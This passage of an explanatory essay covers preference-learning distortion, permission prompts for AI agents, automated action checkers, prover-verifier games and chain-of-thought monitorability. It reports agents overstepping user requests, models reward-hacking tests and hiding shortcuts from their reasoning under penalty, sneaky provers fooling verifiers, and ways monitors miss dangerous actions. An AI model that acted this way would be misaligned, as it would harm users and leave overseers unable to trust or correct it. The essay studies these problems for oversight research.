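Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on fitted scores, has worse guarantees. It gives each answer a single score, as if every comparison came from what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate scoring model but has the same distortion in their analysis. Developers usually also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and this limit makes the worst case for RLHF and DPO much worse:

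| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion when the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, and at most of the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound for some ways of choosing pairs |

The entries describe how the worst case behaves when β is large. The second column compares against the best model that stays equally close to the starting point.

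### Why it matters which answers raters see together

The exponential result comes from answers that raters rarely see side by side. Suppose that 96 raters in 100 value answer C at 1, answer A at 0.22 and answer B at 0, while the other four value B at 1 and A and C at 0. On average, A is worth about five times as much as B, and with β at 4.60 it would win about 70% of direct comparisons with B. But if raters almost always see A or B next to C, B wins 4.9% of its comparisons, mostly because of the four raters who favor it, and A wins 4.6%, so RLHF gives B the higher score.

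This does no harm if the model can learn to give answer C. But if the model almost never produces C at the start and has to stay close to its starting point, training mostly shifts it from A towards B. A developer could run into this problem by reusing comparisons of another model's answers. NLHF avoids it by comparing A with B directly. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the same model the developer is training.

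Near-duplicate answers can cause a similar error. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, standard training ranks answers by how often they beat an alternative drawn at random from a pool. If the pool contains 40 paraphrases of one answer, any answer that beats the paraphrases will rank higher than it should. One remedy gives less weight to answers that are close to many others in the pool, but somebody still has to decide when two answers count as close.

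Public rankings of AI models can have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena asks users to choose between answers from two anonymous models and fits scores to their choices with the same formula, so the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another on the list. Gölz and colleagues were also concerned that the site showed new and highly ranked models more often, because their results depend on which pairs people see.

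### Losses outside the worst case

Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to how much people usually lose. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, estimated the usual loss from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated each rating as the coffee's value to that person and simulated one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee always won. They then trained several methods on the comparisons, each of which produced a lottery over the coffees. To measure the loss, they used other people's ratings to compare each method's lottery with the best single lottery for each of six overlapping groups, including groups based on age, coffee expertise and having children.

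NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group did worst. This is a fairly small loss, given that the theory guarantees nothing when people make no mistakes in their comparisons. But serving all four coffees equally often, with no training, gave a lower distortion of 1.12. Training on everybody's comparisons raised average welfare but made several groups worse off.

Brodkey and colleagues also tested their own method, which can serve different lotteries to different groups, and it reduced the figure to 1.08. It still needs only one comparison from each person, but it also requires information about which groups a user belongs to. They suggest using what an account already holds, such as settings and saved memories. Raters would do no extra work, but users would have to disclose more about themselves.

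The low ratios are partly due to the design of the test. Every lottery had to stay fairly close to an equal mix, which limited how bad any of them could be, and a disliked coffee does much less harm than a missed connection. The researchers also chose the groups after looking at some of the data. In a second test, a language model playing 16 personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The worst-group figures were 1.36 for NLHF and 1.07 for the group-based method, but simulated ratings are weaker evidence about people.

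Developers can also ask each rater for slightly more. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from the same person can reveal how preferences vary across a population, under some assumptions about their structure. If each person's two comparisons stay linked, a developer can see which preferences go together, which she could not learn from single comparisons by different people. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers can achieve something similar. The time raters take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel, without extra effort from them, though a slow choice might only mean that the rater was reading in a second language.

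The most direct option is to ask people how much a better answer is worth to them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) collected 25,000 judgments of what people would pay for one response over another. It proves that comparisons alone cannot reliably identify the model people would like best, because they don't show whether fixing a factual error in one answer matters more than improving the style of another. Models trained with the payment judgments did better on benchmarks than models trained on comparisons alone. But naming a price takes more thought than picking a favourite, and the same amount of money means more to a poor person than to a rich one.

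### Adding up different people's welfare

Every distortion ratio assumes that one person's welfare can be added to another's. Giving each of the 100 customers one point to divide is one way to treat them equally, but it does not show that a point means the same to all of them. If a point meant only a fiftieth as much to each of the 49 as to each of the 51, A would become the better choice, because the 51 would gain 1.02 points and the 49 would lose the equivalent of 0.98. No number of extra bits about what customers prefer would settle how to compare one customer's points with another's.

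Using the average is also a moral choice. Halpern and colleagues describe one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person may not be enough to identify the fairer response, even with unlimited raters.

The average also covers only the population from which the developer draws raters. If everyone in that population were a fit 25-year-old, a method could achieve a ratio of 1 and still recommend the 50-minute connection in Madrid. Asking each rater for more bits would not help the father, because the bits would describe only the raters' preferences.

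## The work of checking what an AI agent did

The father needed someone to check the booking before the agent paid for it. Raters can't do this, because they finish their work before anyone plans the trip. Users have to do it instead, mostly by answering permission prompts. To answer one properly, they have to read the proposed action, work out what it would do and compare that with what they want before deciding, but they can also click "yes" without doing any of this.

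### What one prompt takes

Working out what an agent's action will do is often the hardest part of checking it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a programmer who asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". In one project, this deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. A separate file defines what "clean" does, so the programmer would have to open that file to know what the command would delete.

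Most products give users little help in checking what an agent does. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line, which technical users can sometimes judge but other people usually can't. Products offer more informative displays, such as a preview of the changes, mostly for file edits.

Permission prompts also add up. In a typical Claude Code session, the user gives about four instructions and each sets off about ten actions, by Anthropic's count, though not every action needs permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a rough idea of the time involved. In the study, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, errands and a trip to the airport. Those who had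 to approve all 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, 50 prompts would take less than seven minutes. A programmer who spent a minute on each, opening whatever file the command would run, would need 50 minutes and would have to interrupt her own work 50 times.

Many people don't carefully read the prompts that ask them to approve an AI agent's actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people tend to overrate their own diligence. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

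Practitioners focus their attention sensibly. About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. But this helps only if the danger is visible in the request, and "make clean" looks the same in both projects.

Other users stop answering permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent take every action without asking.

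### The test with 1,053 people

The largest experiment on permission prompts comes from a company that sells an agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no damage, because the command never ran.) Anthropic then put the same commands to auto mode, its automated check. The published totals imply this breakdown:

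| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

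The 13.6% figure is probably too low for people working on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could hurt anyone. A programmer who sees the name of her own database in a delete command has more reason to stop. But the planted commands were obvious, and real mistakes are often harder to spot. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it benefits when agents run longer without stopping.

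Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model assigned the severity scores. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

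Yan, an independent researcher, found people far more alert. Seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of these. They saw only 18 prompts and had reason to reject more than a third of them, so they had less chance to get into a habit of agreeing. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including any price or recipient. Yan's study can't show how much each of these differences mattered, and an unwanted lounge pass is a much milder problem than a deleted database.

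A second group in the same study had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant. The ten included all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of those seven. Some of these approvals were probably sincere, because most people were happy for the agent to phone the airport about their flight even though nobody had told it to.

### Plans and single steps

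Claude Code can also show users a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that plans are closer to how people think about what they want. Users make most of the decisions about what to do but few about how to do it, and a plan is mainly about what to do. A daughter can compare "Fly via Madrid, with 50 minutes to change terminals" with what she knows about how well her father walks, but she can't do the same with a line of code that submits a fare to an airline.

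The gap in rejection rates is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A plan covers many steps, so it gives users more to object to. If they would object to any one step 3% of the time, and a plan stands for 16 steps, the chance that they object to something in it is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

People could reject 39% of plans without reading them any more attentively than they read single requests. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't started yet, and a rejection may only mean "change the second part". The 3% rejection rate for single requests would be about right if 97% of them were harmless. A better test would plant the same mistake in a plan for some users and in a single step for others, and count how many in each group noticed.

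Reading one plan is less work than answering 16 prompts, even if people are no more attentive when they read it, but the agent may then do something else. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked for a change to one project, gave the agent access to the whole workspace and found that it had changed other projects too. A plan is a check only if the software compares later actions with it, as in the flight-booking demonstration, where any mismatch with the approved price would have stopped the payment.

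Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee turned down several requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and tried a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Refusing a command may mean "not this way" or "don't do this at all", but the same button covers both. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools let users say which they mean. They also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because a user who has clicked "allow" 40 times may just be tired or running late.

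### From approving to interrupting

Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

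That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the data. Claude Code at the time started everyone in manual approval, so some of the shift may come from people finding the setting to change it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. People who dislike the tool also leave long before their 750th session, so they are missing from the most experienced group. Interruptions also don't always prevent a failure. About a third supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

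Watching an agent takes effort, and people do less of it when they are short of time. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, but 40% said they sometimes let one run with little monitoring, and 42% said they sometimes skip reading its written reasoning because of time, fatigue or volume. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

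Interrupting an agent also works better for software than for most other tasks. Programmers can usually test code and restore an earlier version, so they can still fix a mistake they notice late. Someone booking a flight has to notice it before the payment goes through. Recognising a mistake is also harder for the beginners who already struggle to say what they want.

### Who pays for the automated check

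An automated check replaces some of the user's attention with computation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company limits that computation. Simple rules clear the safest actions, such as reading a file. For the rest, a model gives a one-word verdict that leans towards blocking. The model reviews the action again, reasoning in writing, only if the first verdict is "block". On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the first verdict alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second review cut that to 0.4%.

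Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the system blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent can often find a safer route by itself, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

When Anthropic took over the cost of these checks on four of its plans, it said it planned to do the same for enterprise customers and people who pay by the token. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company is well placed to carry this cost because improving the check helps every user at once, whereas the time a programmer spends reading a command helps only that programmer.

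Users still bear the consequences of what the check misses. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The checker has to interpret the same underspecified request as the agent. For example, a user who says "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

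The check is also designed to catch actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. A flight through Madrid at the lowest fare would probably pass, because it is what the woman asked for. The check would help protect her from an agent that empties her bank account, but she would still have to find the short connection herself.

Letting users set rules in advance might seem a fairer way to divide the work. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions back where they started. They had fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules, there was no reliable saving. They also blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, less than either of the other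 groups. The study can't say why. (Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison a little less secure.)

### Who takes the blame

Whoever approves an action may also have to answer for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can be blamed when an automated system fails, even if that person had only limited control over it. She calls the operator a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Much of the blame fell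 on them, although years of automation had given them little practice at this.

A permission prompt can make the person who approves it a crumple zone, taking the blame when the system fails. In Anthropic's test, 910 people approved a dangerous command, and if the command had been real, each log would have recorded a person's approval. An employer or a court could treat that log as proof of consent, even though the design of the prompt made failure the normal result. The worry also burdens employees before anything goes wrong, because an employee who knows that she will answer for every approval has to either read everything or approve some requests unread and hope they are safe.

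Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be shared, but that nearly all of it currently falls on users, whom companies tell to "review" and "double-check" without giving them the means to do so. They think the work wears people down, since someone who mostly approves loses the practice and awareness needed to spot the rare failure. They propose breaks, rotating reviewers and planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. They admit that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against the people it was meant to support.

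The European Union's AI Act places the formal duty of ensuring oversight on companies. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

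On paper, the person in the loop has a right to a workable job. But Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules do little to address whether anyone can meet these demands at every decision. The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On either timetable, Article 14 would not cover most of the prompts described here, because ordinary programming and travel booking are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

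### Whether to keep manual approval

The best argument for manual approval is that the user knows things no automated check has access to. Only the daughter, for example, knows about her father's legs. Approving steps also keeps her in touch with what the agent is doing, and it doesn't require her to trust a check built by the company whose agent she is checking. Anthropic concedes part of this: it calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

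The reply is that hardly anyone stays careful for long, so more prompts can mean less safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every prompt uses up. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, including five dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and a reviewer stops 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If she has to review all 100 actions, she will stop an average of 0.55 dangerous ones. If a filter instead shows her only ten suspicious actions, including four of the dangerous ones, she will stop an average of 0.68 while reviewing a tenth as many actions. Blocking all ten outright would stop four dangerous actions, but the agent would have to find another way to do the six harmless ones.

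The work of checking also grows with the number of agents. A person who supervises five agents can't give each one the attention she would give a single agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any failure reveals it.

The reply is a sound argument against asking users to approve every step, but not against asking them to approve a few important ones. In its February 2026 data, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API, the service other companies use to build on its models, were irreversible. If the same rate held in a session of 40 actions, a user who approved only irreversible ones would see a prompt about once every three sessions. The estimate is rough because a model judged each action by itself. Other kinds of work will also have more irreversible actions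 than programming does. Paying for a flight, for example, is often irreversible. One prompt before the payment that plainly stated the 50 minutes and the change of terminal would have given the woman a fair chance of thinking of her father.

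## What models give up to make their reasoning checkable

A prompt that plainly states the 50 minutes and the change of terminal is easy to check, but the reasoning behind an agent's choice may not be. Developers can train a model to write reasoning that is easier to follow, which saves the checker effort. The model may then get fewer answers right, or need more computation to get the same number right.

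### The prover-verifier game

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but became slower and less accurate with later ones. Checking matters most on questions the model often gets wrong, and the contractors struggled most with those.

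To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between two models. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates how likely each one is to be correct. The prover receives one of two instructions. As the "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing. Each round has three steps:

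1. The researchers gather solutions from earlier provers, half of them correct and half wrong, and train a fresh verifier to tell them apart.
2. They train a fresh prover against that verifier in both roles, using different problems.
3. They add the new solutions to the mix for the next verifier.

The verifier stands in for human judges, who would be too slow and expensive to grade so many solutions. Training on the sneaky solutions exposes it to mistakes that the previous verifier missed.

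The goal is a prover and a verifier with two properties. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x, where 1 means certainly correct and 0 means certainly wrong.

- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v(x, z) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every wrong solution z that any prover of the same kind could write, v(x, z) = 0.

A useful verifier must both accept correct solutions and reject wrong ones, since it could do either alone by giving every solution the same verdict. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties can hold. Real models only come close to having both, so the researchers measured how often the helpful prover was right and how much training the sneaky prover needed to get wrong solutions accepted.

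Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one had only one, a sentence wrongly turned into an equation. The helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they found its solutions as easy to check as those from before the training. They also found later sneaky solutions harder to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Whether a small model could check a solution apparently predicted fairly well whether a hurried person could.

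The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at 60% and 80%. This gap is the original legibility tax, but it is a poor guide to the tax's size today because it comes from 2024 models and one set of easy problems. The method also needs problems with known answers, and there is no answer key for which flight would suit the woman's father.

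Kirchner and colleagues suspect their figure is too pessimistic. Their prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it, whereas a mathematician can fill pages with false starts and then write out a clean proof. They suggest leaving the prover's reasoning as it is and training another model to make it readable.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to be correct and then left it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which is told the true answer, argues for a different one, so that the verifier gets practice. The results on 1,024 maths problems were:

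| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Adding the translator lowered the score by the equivalent of one problem in 1,024. But the models were small even for their time, and nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee report only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They also acknowledge that the joint prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may be another main cause of its low score. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 35-point gap came from making one model do both jobs.

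Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened on 99.8% of test problems. A faithful translation can still leave out how the solver reached that answer. If the solver guessed, the translator may supply a proof that the solver never had. This does little harm in maths, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction between legibility, which lets a reader check an answer, and explainability, which describes how the model reached it.

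A wrong answer from the solver is a bigger problem, because a translator that keeps the answer has to argue for something false, which is also what the sneaky translator is meant to do. During training, Kim and Lee penalised the translator for making wrong answers especially convincing, but they could do this only because they knew which answers were wrong.

For many everyday decisions, people want to check how the answer was reached as well as the answer itself. Suppose an agent picks a hotel for a woman because the hotel pays the agent's owner a commission, and a translator explains that the hotel is close to the wedding she is attending. The explanation is true and the hotel is the same, so the translator counts as faithful. The woman can check the distance on a map, but she can't learn from the explanation whose interests determined the choice. The women who explained their taste in posters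 may also have given reasons of this kind.

### Paying with computation

To find out about the commission, someone would have to read the original reasoning. Developers increasingly give this job to a monitor, usually another model, which reads a chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. One test slips a hint into a question and asks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. The score is

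monitorability = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the other cases.

OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computation in the initial training of the largest as in that of the smallest. It gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one on standard tests and be easier to monitor.

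OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation that the smaller model needs and the small loss in capability when a developer spends that computation on the smaller model, since the larger one would have used it slightly better. Both amounts are imprecise. OpenAI trained each model only once, one of the middle-sized models was off the trend, and the comparison left out how long users would have to wait.

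Some of the work of making reasoning checkable can wait until someone wants to check it. OpenAI tried asking models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint. This improved monitoring, especially when the model's original reasoning was brief. The reasoning that models wrote before replying to the follow-up helped more than the replies did, so a user who sees only the reply would gain less.

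When developers reward a model for correct answers, its reasoning often becomes easier to monitor early in training, even though the reward does not depend on monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this effect is by training two small models on different kinds of data. In the first 300 steps, training on instruction following raised the monitorability score by an average of 0.17, while training on science raised it by only 0.06. Over the next 500 steps, a broad mix of data raised the score another 0.09 above its early peak, science added nothing, and maths lowered it by 0.04. Models that improved at the tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor.

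Developers can apparently get more of this effect with little extra training. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of instruction-following training to two models already trained on other subjects, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other. But Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the written reasoning. A monitor may therefore find such a model easier to predict without getting a fuller account of how it reached its answer.

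Xiong and colleagues found the "gift" by studying how a given model changes during training, while OpenAI found the "tax" by comparing models of different sizes that perform equally well. OpenAI also found that longer reasoning in use helped monitors, but Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer reasoning during training could limit the gains in monitorability. A developer could therefore gain some monitorability early in training without giving anything up, and still have to give something up to keep it in a larger model.

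Models will probably have to give up more to keep their reasoning checkable. In 2025 OpenAI found that training at the scale of the time did little damage to monitorability. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report less reassuring results from the same company. Models can solve more problems without writing any reasoning if they start out better at predicting text or have certain design changes. Further training can also give them more control over what their reasoning contains. Measuring these two abilities is an imperfect way to gauge monitorability, but Wang and colleagues conclude from the results that models' written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

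One such design, recurrent depth, caused alarm in September 2026. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount in a single step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in, much as a person does with a hard sum. Recurrent depth lets a model run the same part of its network repeatedly before it writes anything. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's technique had improved its Astra model but would make less of the model's thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* If silent reasoning comes to need less computation,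 a developer that keeps its model's reasoning in writing gives up a larger saving in computation.

### How much a reader can get out of it

Whether checkable reasoning is worth what the model gives up for it depends on what the reasoning contains and who reads it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score reasoning on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer.

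| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish, or in a different language from the user's request | None of the necessary steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't, or the languages are mixed | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 4 | Easy to follow and entirely in the user's language | Every step needed to reach the answer |

A language model scores the written reasoning, but only on hard problems that the tested model got right. On an easy problem, the model may not need the reasoning it writes, and when its answer is wrong, poor reasoning may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of openness. The five models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage.

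These scores don't measure whether the text matches what happened inside the model, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare the two. Emmons and colleagues chose not to penalise long-winded reasoning, so a chain of thought that takes an hour to read can score as well as one that takes a minute. That choice makes sense if a machine does the reading, but the woman booking her flight would probably stop reading after the first page of fares.

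Perfectly readable text can also tell the reader very little. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short coding tasks in which it could earn full reward with code that passed only the two tests it could see. No part of the reward was based on its reasoning. By the end of training, the reasoning scored 4.0 for legibility and 0.81 for coverage.

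Even complete reasoning is worth less to an actual reader than to an ideal one. Anwar and colleagues' ideal reader knows exactly how likely the model is to produce each output after a given piece of reasoning, and exactly which outputs have the property that the reader is looking for. An actual reader makes two kinds of error. The information gap, G, measures how badly she predicts the output from the reasoning. The elicitation error, E, measures how badly she judges the output once she knows it. Both are zero for a perfect reader, and they limit how much accuracy she can lose:

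accuracy of the ideal reader − accuracy of the actual reader ≤ √(2(G + E))

If G and E add up to 0.02, the actual reader can be at most 20 percentage points less accurate than the ideal one. To halve that limit, she would have to cut the combined error to a quarter of its current size.

In the Lisbon example, the daughter might read a line of airport codes and not realise that the agent was about to book a change of terminal, which would be an information gap. Or she might understand the booking but not know that the walk between terminals is too long for her father, which would be an elicitation error. Clearer reasoning from the agent would fix the first problem, but it would help with the second only if the agent also mentioned the distance. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, so making the reasoning easier to read may remove only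 the smaller part of the loss.

They also tried to make reasoning more informative by rewarding a model when its reasoning made its output easier to predict. In the coding tasks, where the model also earned reward for satisfying a monitor, this raised coverage from 1.67 to 2.60 with almost no loss of legibility. The effect on accuracy varied. In a separate test on hard science questions, a larger model trained this way got 81.6% right, compared with 91.4% for the same model trained only on the task. With a prompt that explained how the reward worked, the figures were 90.0% and 89.8%. Because the roughly ten-point gap disappeared when the prompt changed, it may have more to do with the details of training than with any basic conflict between being right and being clear.

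### A penalty on the wrong text

Rewarding clear reasoning is safer than punishing reasoning that looks bad. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example with code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The run was small and did not produce Argon or any other released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

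Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The shortcuts the model mentioned would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, which a developer who counted only those would have seen as a 10% improvement. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46.

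Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions, though it comes from a single small experiment. The omissions resemble those of a patient who stops telling a doctor about pain that he dismisses, except that the patient decides what to leave out and a model needs no wish to hide anything. Training makes whatever it penalises less common, and here it could change the model's words more easily than its behaviour.

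Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback of that policy is that a developer who sees a model describe a shortcut must not use the description directly to train the habit away. The developer has to find the fault in the finished work, which usually takes better tests or more of someone's time.

### Who pays for checkable reasoning

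Making a model's reasoning easier to check can lower its accuracy. Users bear this loss, called the legibility tax, because they receive the wrong answers. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes they catch in return. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly but is hard to follow, so its user catches only 30% of its mistakes. A more legible model answers 60 correctly, and she catches 80% of its mistakes. She misses 14 mistakes with the first model and 8 with the second.

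| | Right answers | Mistakes she catches | Mistakes she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to follow | 80 | 6 | 14 |
| Legible | 60 | 32 | 8 |

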